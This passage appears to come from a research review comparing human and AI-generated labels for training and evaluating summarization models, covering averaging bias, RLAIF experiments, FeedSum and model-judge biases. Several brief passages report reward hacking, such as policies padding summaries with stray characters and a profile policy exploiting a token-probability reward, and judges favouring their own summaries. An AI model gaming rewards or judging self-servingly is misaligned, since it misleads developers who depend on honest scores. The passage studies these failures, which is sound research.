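Both tests depend on the quality of the human labels. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) examined labels that mark a whole summary as faithful or unfaithful. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. The researchers suspected that people instead call a summary faithful if most of it is right, a tendency they call averaging bias.

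Five open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters judged each sentence of a summary separately, and the verdicts were then combined in two ways. The strict rule takes the lowest verdict, so a three-sentence summary with one false sentence scores 0. The mean rule gives the same summary 0.67. If people apply the strict rule and the models are accurate enough, the strict score should correlate better with the human labels than the mean does.

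The researchers ran this comparison on four benchmarks. They also looked for summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. For up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark, they checked whether the source supported the sentences that all five models had flagged.

| Benchmark | Models for which the mean rule fit better | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all five models | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
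|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The confirmed errors include a summary saying Barcelona are six points clear, when the article said the manager was six games from the title. Others are less serious. One summary ends with a link to more Manchester United news, and another with "This report will be updated as events warrant." A rater might reasonably have ignored these.

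The two benchmarks with the clearest results are the least relevant to human judgments of summaries. HaluEval's labels don't come from raters; its creators treated published reference summaries as faithful and had ChatGPT write unfaithful versions. AggreFact-Other consists mostly of answers to questions, and when the researchers checked a random sample of its sentences, more than half were fragments or too unclear to judge. On the other two benchmarks, the mean rule fit better for only three of the five models, usually by a small margin. Simulations by Zhang and colleagues show that the margin can be small even when many labels follow the mean rule. On AggreFact-CNN, it would be only 0.03 even if 60% of the labels did, so the comparison is weak evidence in either direction.

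The method relies on model judges, whose mistakes affect the strict score more than the mean, because one false alarm brings the strict score to 0. The researchers calculated the highest error rates at which the comparison would still hold, then checked the models' labels against labels they had made themselves for 25 summaries per benchmark. All the estimated error rates were below the limits, but the samples were too small to be sure that the true rates were. For AggreFact-CNN, the limit is 17.5%, while the upper ends of the five models' 95% confidence intervals are between 22% and 26%. The calculation also assumes that errors in different sentences are independent.

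Even a clear result would not prove that people average, because the mathematical argument shows only that they are not applying the strict rule perfectly. Raters who apply it but overlook some errors would produce a similar pattern, since they are more likely to notice at least one error in a summary that has several. This seems a plausible explanation for AggreFact-CNN, where about 60% of the labels come from projects in which raters marked specific errors instead of giving an overall impression.

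The review of flagged sentences is more convincing than the correlations, despite its weaknesses. It was small, the researchers did the checking themselves, and they judged only sentences that the models had flagged, so they could tell which ones were suspect. Still, most of the flagged sentences were unfaithful, which means the models caught errors in summaries that people had approved. The models also missed errors. In the random sample from AggreFact-CNN, the researchers found a mixture of faithful and unfaithful sentences in 7 of 25 summaries, or 28%. Across the whole benchmark, the models found such a mixture in 14%.

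Zhang and colleagues also tested the mean rule within sentences. They had a model split sentences from two other datasets into individual claims, about five per sentence, and the mean rule again fit the human labels better for every model on both datasets. They then reviewed 20 sentences that people had approved but in which all five models had flagged a claim as unsupported, and confirmed an error in nine. One of the nine described support for a resolution as unanimous, but the source had only "the ayes have it".

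A reward model trained on labels like these would learn to penalize one false detail in an otherwise good summary only slightly. An AI labeler that penalized the detail more would agree less often with the human labels.

### Raters who use models, and raters swayed by style

Human labels may also reflect a language model's judgment. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid crowd workers to summarize medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. A later study by some of the same researchers estimated about 30% for a similar task. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to copy text reduced model use by about half.

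These workers were writing summaries, and raters who only choose between two summaries may have less reason to use a model. If they do use one, their choices will tend to match an AI labeler's even when both are wrong. This is unlikely to have affected the Reddit labels, which date from 2020, before such tools were widely available, but it is a greater concern for human labels collected now.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how assertive a model's writing was and found that raters missed more factual errors when the text sounded confident. A policy trained on labels from such raters could raise its score by sounding more certain.

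### Marking errors in real summaries

Asking raters to mark the exact words that are wrong should make them more careful than asking for an overall verdict. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, tried this with short promotional hotel summaries from the travel site trivago. They recruited 124 crowd workers to mark errors in 496 summaries, with two workers per summary, and gave the task to the models GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemma 3 as well.

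Each worker's batch included two summaries with obvious errors as attention checks. In one, a hotel in Dubai had views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed the checks, even though passing earned a bonus. Gemma 3 and o3-mini both passed.

The workers also marked many correct passages as errors. Experts at trivago reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. The problem was worse for hotels with longer descriptions, and Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked a detail as unsupported when they couldn't find it quickly.

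The researchers measured how far two sets of markings overlapped, on a scale where 1 means identical markings. The two groups of workers scored 0.34 against each other for longer descriptions and 0.28 for shorter ones. GPT-4o scored between 0.19 and 0.26 against the workers for longer descriptions and between 0.27 and 0.29 for shorter ones. On the shorter descriptions, it matched people about as well as they matched each other. But it marked about twice as many passages as either group and often gave nonsensical reasons. In contrast, o3-mini marked very few errors, though those it marked were usually real, and Gemma 3 missed many details that the descriptions didn't support.

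All three models are old, and current models may not share their weaknesses. The human labels are still a problem, because a newer model that marked only real errors would disagree with the workers on more than half of the passages they marked.

A measure can agree with human raters even if it barely accounts for meaning. In an earlier part of the project, about 20 raters who had passed an attention check judged whether each of 120 hotel summaries contained an error. Measuring how many of a summary's words also appeared in the hotel's description gave a correlation of 0.63 with their judgments. Yet inserting "not" into a sentence, which would reverse its meaning, would hardly change that measure.

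### Testing with errors made on purpose

Researchers can avoid relying on raters by putting an error into a good summary, so that the right answer is known in advance. Stiennon and colleagues did this by swapping the roles of the people in the posters' own TL;DRs. Their larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

They also had raters make small edits to improve summaries, then asked other people to choose between the original and the edited version. People preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time and the reward model 82.8%. When the edit made the summary shorter, people still preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the reward model did so only 62.6%. The reward model was biased toward longer summaries, which the overall figures didn't show.

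## Summarizers trained on model labels compared with those trained on human labels

A developer can test whether AI labels are good enough by training one policy on AI labels and another on human labels, then asking people which summaries they prefer. Measuring agreement with human raters cannot settle the question. Lee and colleagues ran this experiment on the Reddit data. Their results are especially important because later work has mostly used another model to judge the summaries.

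### One set of pairs, two sets of labels

Both policies started from the same supervised baseline, an extra-small PaLM 2 model trained on the posters' TL;DRs. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models on the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released, about 92,000 by their count. One learned from the raters' original choices, and the other from the large PaLM 2 model's choices on the same pairs. Both reward models were also extra-small. The one trained on AI labels started from the supervised baseline, and the one trained on human labels started from the model before any summarization training, because each was more accurate that way.

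The researchers then trained each policy for eight passes through the training posts with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm. Both policies often ended their summaries with stray periods and spaces, possibly because these raised the reward model's score. The researchers removed these characters before showing the summaries to anyone.

Because a policy changes throughout training, the researchers had to choose which saved version to evaluate. For each policy, they took four versions that scored highly on validation posts, used an off-the-shelf language model to estimate how often each one beat the baseline, and read a dozen examples themselves. A model's judgments therefore helped select the policy trained on human labels. Human labels also slightly influenced the AI-label policy, since the researchers had picked the labeling prompt by its agreement with human raters. Neither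 policy was purely "human" or "AI", but neither overlap seems large enough to explain the results.

The evaluators saw a post with a set of summaries from several policies and ranked the summaries from best to worst, with no ties allowed. Across all its experiments, including those on dialogue, the team collected about 2,000 sets, each judged by three people. Agreement among the three, measured by Kendall's W (0 for none, 1 for identical rankings), was between 0.6 and 0.7. The rankings give a win rate for each pair of policies, which is the share of posts for which evaluators preferred one policy's summary to the other's.

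| Comparison | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Human labels against the baseline | 73% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% |

In the uncorrected figures, no difference between AI and human labels is statistically significant. Evaluators also preferred both policies' summaries to the posters' own TL;DRs, 79% of the time for the policy trained on AI labels and 80% for the one trained on human labels.

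The correction matters because the trained policies wrote more. Their summaries averaged 164 characters with AI labels and 161 with human labels, compared with 132 for the baseline. Lee and colleagues estimated how length affected the evaluators by fitting a logistic regression to their choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\!\left(a + b\,\frac{\text{length of A's summary}}{\text{length of B's summary}}\right)$$

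Setting the ratio of lengths to 1 after fitting $a$ and $b$ gives a predicted win rate of $\sigma(a+b)$ for summaries of equal length. Controlling for length in this way removes more than half of each policy's advantage over the baseline.

The length-corrected figures probably understate the improvement. A summary that includes an important fact the baseline left out will usually be longer, and the regression cannot separate the value of that fact from a preference for longer text. Still, length can account for all of the improvement in some cases. When the researchers used another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label gave a meaningful improvement over the baseline after the correction.

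### What an even split can hide

Two policies that are preferred equally often can make different mistakes. In one published example, the poster bought a used computer from a friend for 5,000 kr and a monitor elsewhere for about 2,000 kr, partly with a card the family shares. The poster's mother wants the computer returned, and the poster asks who is right. The AI-label policy mentioned the shared card but wrongly gave the price of the computer as 7,000 kr. The human-label policy got both prices right but left out the card, a serious omission given the question. It also wrote that the mother requires her permission for large purchases, although the post only says that she has to be told about them.

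When Lee and colleagues read the summaries, they noticed that the human-label policy sometimes invented plausible details that the AI-label policy did not, such as stating that a poster was 20 years old. The AI-label policy's summaries were sometimes less fluent, with run-on sentences, and several ended with "How do I get over this?" although the poster had not asked that.

To check these impressions, they had people rank summaries of 70 posts for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which policy wrote each summary. The differences were not significant, but a sample of 70 can only reveal large differences. If two policies were equally accurate, chance alone could give either one 38% to 62% of the preferences. A policy that invented details in 5% of its summaries would be hard to tell from one that did so in 10%. The experiment therefore left open whether AI labels reduce hallucination.

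The win rates may also not reflect some differences in quality, because the evaluators were people comparing summaries of short posts, much like the raters who supplied the human labels. If the AI labeler penalized errors that people tend to overlook, the policy trained on its labels would make fewer of those errors, but its win rate would barely reflect the improvement.

### Smaller labelers, direct scores and mixed labels

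In the main experiment, the labeler was much larger than the policy, so the policy might have been learning from a more capable model. To test this, Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with the extra-small PaLM 2 model as the labeler. Evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, or 59% after the length correction. The 68% is not significantly lower than the 71% for the large labeler (p = 0.07).

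This is surprising, given the extra-small labeler's low agreement with human raters and strong position bias. Averaging its preferences over both orders of the summaries probably helped, because it gave more influence to pairs where the labeler responded to the content than to pairs where its preference depended on position.

The researchers also trained a policy directly on the extra-small labeler's scores, without a reward model, a method they call direct RLAIF. Evaluators preferred this policy to the baseline 74% of the time (65% after correction). They preferred it to the policy trained with the same labeler and a reward model 60% of the time (56% after correction).

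Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons. A reward model is an imperfect copy of the labeler and, unlike the labeler, it becomes less reliable as the policy's writing changes. A third possible reason is that scoring summaries one at a time avoids the labeler's position bias.

However, direct scoring needs many more judgments. Eight passes through the roughly 117,000 training posts would require more than 900,000 scores, while the ordinary method labels 92,000 pairs once. This is presumably manageable with a small labeler and short posts, and the researchers chose the small model to reduce computing costs.

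Combining human and AI labels didn't help. The researchers had the large labeler judge summaries from the human-label policy and the baseline, then trained a new reward model on both sets of labels. The resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone in the same evaluation. The difference was not significant. When evaluators compared the two policies directly, they preferred the mixed one 48% of the time. The researchers note that other mixtures might work, such as training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved summaries, or using far more AI labels than human ones.

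### The less accurate reward model gave the better policy

Before reinforcement learning, a developer can measure how often a reward model gives the higher score to the summary a human rater picked, using comparisons the model has not seen. The reward model trained on human labels did so 79.3% of the time and the one trained on AI labels 74.2%, but evaluators liked the summaries from the two resulting policies equally.

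Lee and colleagues also trained two policies on labels from the large PaLM 2 model, one using the basic prompt and the other using the detailed prompt and a rationale. The reward model trained on the basic prompt's labels was more accurate, at 77.9% against 74.2%, but surprisingly, evaluators preferred the detailed-prompt policy's summaries 59% of the time (55% after correction). The figures in the table come from several separate evaluations.

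| Source of the labels | Labeler agreement | Reward model accuracy | Policy's win rate over the baseline | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | – | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |
| Large model, detailed prompt with rationale | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% (67% in a second evaluation) | 59% (63%) |
| Large model, basic prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| Extra-small model | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

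Reward model accuracy varies by 13 points, but nearly all the corrected win rates are within 2 points of each other. The two figures for the detailed prompt show that the same recipe can vary by 4 points between evaluations, so the small differences in the last two columns mean very little.

Some of the gap between the first two reward models arises because the same raters labeled both the test pairs and the human-label model's training data. That model therefore scores higher for learning the raters' habits, including bad ones. If the raters preferred longer summaries, for example, learning that preference would raise the model's accuracy without making it a better measure of quality.

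The test also uses existing summaries, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward model has to rank new summaries from a policy being trained to raise its score. A model that ranks existing summaries well may have a flaw that the policy learns to exploit, and a less accurate model may have no such flaw.

The similar results may also mean that most of the improvement was easy to teach. The baseline's summaries were short and often left out important details, and even a poor labeler can recognize that a fuller summary is better. The penalty for moving away from the baseline then keeps each policy from improving much further. If this is right, the Reddit task is too easy to reveal much about label quality, and a task on which the baseline was already good would better distinguish good labels from poor ones. The experiments, which trained few policies per setting, don't directly support any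 of these explanations. Lee and colleagues conclude only that the best test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people evaluate the result.

### The objection that imitation would do as well

A model that labels summaries can also write them, so a developer could train the policy to imitate those summaries instead of using the labels. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that imitating the labeler works at least as well as training on its labels for instruction following, which means answering users' general requests.

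One study distinguishes between the teacher, which writes the example answers for supervised training, and the critic, which supplies the preference labels. In popular training recipes of the time, the teacher was GPT-3.5 and the critic was the stronger GPT-4. With that combination, preference training after the supervised stage improved most models' win rates by more than 10 points. But models trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers did as well or better, and when GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, preference training added little or nothing. The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

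The critic also evaluated the results, using the same prompt to compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. No people judged them. This should have favored preference training, which optimizes directly for the critic's judgments, so imitation's success is more convincing.

Sharma and colleagues and several later teams used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. Its loss for one pair is:

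$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the supervised model it started from. This is the reward model's loss, except that each response's score is now $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$. Training therefore makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

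A simulation in the same paper shows how imitating the teacher could work better than training on preference labels. It has 100 possible answers, and the teacher's are usually around the 80th percentile in quality, while the student's are around the 40th. Labels on pairs of the student's answers teach it to prefer its better ones, but almost none of its answers are as good as the teacher's, so imitation gives better answers on average. Training on labels could do better if the pairs included answers better than the teacher's.

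The objection applies to part of the Reddit experiment. The baseline learned from Reddit users' one-line summaries of their own posts, which were often careless, and the large PaLM 2 model could probably have written better ones. Some of the 71% win rate over the baseline may therefore reflect a weak baseline, and a policy trained to imitate PaLM 2's summaries would have been a useful comparison. Imitation would also have taken less compute, because a model reads the source once to write a summary and at least twice to label a pair in both orders.

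Both policies started from the same baseline, so the comparison between AI and human labels is not affected. Sharma and colleagues also warn against extending their result to human feedback. People may not make the effort to write thousands of good answers, or may not know enough to do so, but they can still recognize a better answer.

### FeedSum and the value of detailed feedback

Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, tested both preference training and imitation on summaries. They took 2,000 documents from each of seven sources, including news, medical papers, government reports and meetings, and had 13 models summarize them. The models ranged from older summarizers such as BART to GPT-4 Turbo. After removing failed cases and documents too long for the labeler, they had a dataset, FeedSum, of about 125,000 document-summary pairs, each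 with feedback from a language model.

The researchers produced four versions of the feedback:

- one overall score from 1 to 5, given by Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model
- the same kind of score from the larger Llama 3 70B
- separate scores from Llama 3 70B for faithfulness, coverage and conciseness
- detailed checks by Llama 3 70B, which examined each sentence for support in the source and each key fact for inclusion in the summary

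The detailed checks give percentages, such as the share of faithful sentences. To get preference labels, the researchers paired a summary that scored at least 4 out of 5 (or 80%) with one of the same document that scored at least 1 point (or 20 percentage points) lower. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 92,000 such pairs from each version.

For a sample of 70 documents, three crowd workers checked the facts in each summary and matched its sentences to key facts that people had identified.

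| Summarizer | Faithful sentences | Key facts covered | Sentences that convey key facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before preference training | 90.2% | 63.6% | 78.4% |
| Trained on overall scores from the 8B model | 86.8% | 66.9% | 82.6% |
| Trained on overall scores from the 70B model | 94.7% | 67.5% | 84.0% |
| Trained on three scores from the 70B model | 92.5% | 66.4% | 86.9% |
| Trained on detailed checks by the 70B model | 98.0% | 69.7% | 95.9% |
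| Llama 3 70B before preference training | 95.3% | 65.9% | 79.2% |

Detailed checks gave the best result on every measure. The weak labeler's overall scores made the summaries slightly more complete and concise but less faithful, as one would expect from a labeler that misses unsupported statements. The 3.4-point drop in faithfulness could be chance, since the test used only 70 documents. Even with the best feedback, coverage improved much less than conciseness.

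Another weakness of the overall scores was that Llama 3 70B rated nearly all summaries from modern language models highly and most of those from older summarizers poorly. The preference labels therefore mainly reflected what kind of model had written a summary. With detailed checks, 19% of the preferred summaries came from the older summarizers and 69% of the rejected ones came from language models, so the pairs contained more information about individual errors.

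Asking the judge for three scores was no better than asking for one. Extra criteria don't seem to help by themselves if the judge still forms a general impression of the whole summary. Optimizing a single criterion also had drawbacks: in a model-judged test, a policy trained only for conciseness covered 9 points fewer of the key facts than before.

Song and colleagues also compared preference training with imitation, but used a model as the judge. Training Llama 3 8B to imitate the highest-scoring available summary of each document raised its average on the three measures from 0.632 to 0.672, while DPO on the detailed feedback raised it to 0.735. Training the model to imitate the human-written summaries that came with the documents made its summaries less faithful and less complete.

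These figures favor preference training partly because the same model labeled the training data and evaluated the summaries, using the same kind of detailed checks. The human evaluation is better evidence against the imitation argument. The trained 8B model outscored its labeler, Llama 3 70B, on all three measures, which would be unlikely if it had only imitated the 70B model's summaries. The result also fits the exception in Sharma and colleagues' simulation, because FeedSum's pairs came from many models and could include better summaries than the labeler would have written.

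In FeedSum, a policy trained on 5,000 AI-labeled pairs scored an average of 0.702, compared with 0.666 for one trained on an existing set of human feedback covering about 1,000 summaries. This doesn't settle whether AI labels are better than human ones, because the amounts of data differed and the evaluator again shared the AI labeler's standards. AI labels have a clearer advantage in cost. Detailed human feedback on 2,025 summaries cost more than $30,000, or about $15 per summary.

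A separate reward model also performed poorly here. When the researchers trained one on the detailed feedback and used it for reinforcement learning, the average fell to 0.619, below the starting point. They suspect that the reward model couldn't reproduce the labeler's detailed judgments in a single score. Together with the results for direct scoring on Reddit, this suggests that much of the information in an AI labeler's feedback can be lost before it reaches the policy.

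### Very small models as labelers

In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) used a model with 125 million parameters to label training data for policies with 1.3 to 13 billion. They split the Reddit comparisons into two halves of 46,000 each, trained the labeler on the human labels in one half, and used it to label the other. They then trained one set of policies on the model's labels and a matching set on the human labels for the same pairs.

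The policies trained on the small model's labels scored higher at every size, but a reward model assigned the scores, and no people judged the summaries. If the reward model and the small labeler had both learned simple patterns from human preferences, such as favoring fuller answers, that similarity would raise the scores.

Tao and Li looked for an explanation in a larger dialogue experiment, where the small model agreed with human labels on 60.6% of pairs. When the two disagreed, the reward model preferred the same response as the small model 44.3% of the time. Tao and Li conclude that many of the disagreements were close calls or human mistakes. They also trained a policy only on labels that contradicted the human ones, and it still improved on the untrained model. Some of that improvement probably came from the first stage of training, in which the policy imitates the chosen responses,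 because many responses that humans rejected are good enough to learn from.

In the dialogue experiment, the small labeler also gave better results than GPT-4, again according to a reward model. The comparison is uneven because the small model had trained on tens of thousands of human labels, while GPT-4 had only a prompt. A labeler like this is best seen as a way to get more use out of existing human labels. It learns what raters tend to pick, so it is likely to share their blind spots, while a general-purpose model has different ones.

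### Model judges as rewards since 2025

Developers now often have a model score summaries during training instead of copying the human labeling procedure, and the results depend heavily on what the model is asked to do.

The simplest arrangement, in which a model's original version judges its summaries, can fail badly. Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*, trained four open reasoning models this way on Reddit posts. Their overall scores on SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries, fell by an average of 26.1 points. One model's score dropped from 83.8 to 30.9, another's from 78.3 to 40.8 and a third's from 95.6 to 81.8, while the fourth's barely changed. Feng and colleagues attribute the declines to poor feedback from the judge. Training the same models to imitate the Reddit users' TL;DRs raised the scores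 of three of them.

This comparison uses benchmark scores rather than human preferences, and the models were trained on Reddit posts but tested on news. Even so, drops of 40 or 50 points are too large to dismiss, and they contrast sharply with the success of direct scoring in 2024. The 2024 policy had first learned to summarize from examples, and the researchers had used a second check to help choose among its saved versions. Either difference might explain the contrast, but no experiment has tested either one separately.

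Giving the judge a narrower task seems safer. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a language model listed the main topics of each source and of the summary. The reward was higher when the two lists matched, and a second reward kept the length near a target. On sets of news articles, the trained policy's summaries overlapped more with human-written ones than did those of a policy trained with a reward model based on human preferences. That reward model was small and general-purpose, so this is weak evidence about human labels collected for the task. Separately, GPT-4.1 preferred the topic-trained policy's summaries to the untrained model's in 79 of 100 cases, or 69 with the order reversed. People rated the topic lists but did not judge which summaries were better.

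Liu, Ding and Henao (2026), in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, used FeedSum's detailed scores to address the conflict between coverage and conciseness. Their training penalizes the policy whenever it gives a lower-scoring summary a higher probability than a higher-scoring one. The ranking also depends on the prompt, so users can ask for a fuller summary, a shorter one or a balance of the two. The scores for both training and evaluation came from models.

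People had a larger role in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers short user profiles compiled from several sources. OpenAI's o1 model scored the profiles for accuracy, coverage and conciseness, and human annotators verified its scores and reasons. One policy learned to exploit its reward, which was based on a model's token probabilities, and its profiles scored lower for accuracy and conciseness.

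The most independent test of a trained summarizer comes from a different use of summaries. AI agents that work on long tasks build up records of their actions that are expensive to keep rereading. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, trained a model with 2 billion parameters to condense these records. During training, they hide about half of the original record and have a second model reconstruct the missing parts with the help of the summary. A model judge then compares the reconstruction with the original. The reward for a summary $S$ is:

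$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}(r_i + p_i) - \lambda\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

$\Omega$ is the set of hidden passages. For each passage, $r_i$ is the share of its content that the second model recovered, and $p_i$ is the share of the reconstruction that the original supports. The last term penalizes length, where $|S|$ is the summary's length, $L_{\max}$ is the maximum allowed, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty.

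The judge only compares two versions of a passage and doesn't have to decide whether a summary is good. If the summary leaves out something that the second model can't infer from context, the reconstruction is likely to be worse. Omissions therefore count against the summarizer even if no reader would have noticed them.

The researchers measured whether agents could still do their work using the summaries. On a set of real software problems, an agent solved 63% with the full record, 59% with summaries from the trained model, at about a quarter of the cost, and 51% with summaries from the same model before training. This measure does not depend on human or model preferences, but it detects only the omissions and errors that mattered for the task.

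## Biases of model judges when they compare summaries

If a model judge usually prefers GPT-4's summaries, the judge may be biased, or GPT-4 may write better summaries. A judge that favors long summaries may also be biased, or the long summaries may be better because they can include more of the important points. Either preference is a bias only if it persists when the summaries are equally good.

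Researchers can test a model judge for bias by checking whether it still favors one kind of summary when people rate the summaries as equally good. This method accounts for every difference between the summaries at once, but it costs money and is affected by whatever the raters overlook. Researchers can also change a single feature, such as a summary's length, and see whether the verdict changes. This requires no human ratings, but it only works for features they can change without affecting quality. Studies of self-preference, a judge's bias toward its own summaries, have had to use less direct methods because nobody can change who wrote a summary while keeping its wording the same.

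### Self-preference and self-recognition

A judge shows self-preference if it rates its own output above work that people consider equally good. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models do this because they recognize their own writing. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 summarized 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, which also include human-written summaries. The researchers matched the punctuation and capitalization of all the summaries so that formatting would not reveal the author.

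Each model then judged summaries in two formats. In the paired format, it saw one of its own summaries next to one from another source and chose the better one, then in a separate prompt chose the one it had written. The researchers averaged its probabilities over both orders of the summaries. In the single format, the model saw one summary and either rated it from 1 to 5 or answered yes or no to whether it had written it. Self-recognition here means only that a model's answers about authorship are better than chance, not that it has any notion of itself.

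When shown two summaries, GPT-4 identified its own 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the other two models tested. All three models preferred their own summaries in these pairs, most strongly over human ones. Self-recognition and self-preference were both weaker when the models judged one summary at a time. In that setup, Llama 2 gave similar scores to summaries from every source, and GPT-4 nearly always answered that it had not written the summary, even when it had.

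To test whether models prefer their own summaries because they recognize them, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify which summaries were theirs. After 500 training examples, both models were right more than 90% of the time. As a model got better at recognizing its summaries, its preference for them rose roughly linearly. The effect was the same when models were trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

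To test whether any training would have this effect, the researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks: picking the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels, always answering "1", and answering at random. These models showed the same relationship between self-recognition and self-preference, so training did not raise self-preference without also raising self-recognition. The researchers also checked whether the trained models wrote better summaries, but judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training.

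### Better summaries or biased judges

A model may still prefer its own summaries because they are better, and Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human ratings to rule this out. Instead, they compare how two models judge the same pairs. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average share of 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.5. If both applied the same standard, the shares would add up to 1. They add up to 1.2, so in some pairs each model prefers its own summary, and they cannot both be right. In the study, the totals exceeded 1 for every pair of models.

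This is good evidence that the models favor their own summaries, but recognizing them may not be the reason. A model that has learned to write a certain kind of summary may also have learned to rate that kind highly, whoever wrote it.

Position bias could also explain the straight-line relationship between recognition and preference. A model that always picks the first summary scores 0.5 on both once the two orders are averaged. Llama 2 reversed its choice in 89% of pairs when the order changed, and GPT-3.5 did so in 58%, so position bias kept both models' scores near 0.5 on both measures. Training that made their answers depend more on the text would tend to raise both scores together, and training them to always answer "1" would return both to 0.5. The control tasks can't rule out this explanation, because they would produce the same line.

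In another test, the researchers told the judges who had written each summary, sometimes falsely. On XSum, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. The names had no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail or with Llama 2. This shows that a name can sway some judges, but not that they rely on recognizing their own summaries when no name is given. The researchers say their evidence that recognition causes the preference is incomplete, and suggest paraphrasing a model's summaries to see whether its preference for them disappears.

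The comparison of two models' shares also does not cover human summaries, against which self-preference was strongest. Many of the human summaries in CNN/DailyMail are poor. Stiennon and colleagues had people rate summaries on a seven-point scale. The human summaries averaged 5.54, while those by T5, a model trained to imitate them, averaged 5.92 at almost the same length. Copying the first three sentences of the article scored 6.23, or an estimated 5.68 after adjusting for length.

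The result surprised the researchers, so they examined the 20 comparisons, out of 143, in which raters had preferred the copied sentences by at least three points. In 13 of them, the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. The human summaries were originally highlights on news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. A judge is often right to prefer a model's summary to one of these.

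### Judges that rarely choose the human summary

The same problem affects a larger study of small judges, *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 6,744 model-written summaries and more than 94,000 judgments comparing them with human-written summaries. The articles came from CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum, a dataset of how-to articles. The nine judges were GPT-4o mini and eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. To limit the effect of length, the researchers used only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked the models for about 100 words. They counted a preference only if the judge chose the same summary when the order of the two was swapped.

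The judges rarely chose the human summary. They chose the model's summary most often when it shared few words and short phrases with the human one, a pattern the researchers call overlap bias. Every judge except the smallest showed this bias. The judges even preferred summaries by a model with 1 billion parameters, so they favor model-written text in general, not only their own.

The researchers had models rephrase the human summaries to get summaries with more overlap. As the two texts became more alike, the judges more often picked the same position, first or second, in both orders. Mistral 7B, one of the judges, chose the model's version less than a quarter of the time once the overlap score passed 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

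Even an unbiased judge would show some of this pattern, because any preference should weaken as the two summaries become nearly identical. A model's summary may also overlap less with a human one because it includes a key point that the human one left out. Without human ratings of the same pairs, the study can't separate bias from a correct preference for better summaries.

### Stronger judges and better human summaries

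Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, found the opposite preference. They compared human summaries with those of five leading models from early 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The sources were Chinese novels, research papers, sets of news articles, recorded scientific talks and European Union laws in 24 languages. People and the same five models rated the summaries from 1 to 5 for informativeness (close to coverage), faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and ranked them overall.

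The human raters had passed a test that only 167 of 787 applicants passed. They ranked the human-written summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, and the model judges did so in 70% to 95%. Both groups rated the human-written summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but the human raters found GPT's and Claude's summaries more coherent.

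These figures leave out each judge's scores for its own summaries. Liu and colleagues also report the results with those scores included, and every one of the human summaries' leads shrinks or turns into a larger deficit. For example, human summaries beat Claude's on faithfulness by 0.49 points without Claude's vote and by 0.26 with it. Since Claude's was one of five votes, it must have scored its own summaries about 5 × 0.23 = 1.15 points higher than the other four judges did. The same calculation for every judge gives:

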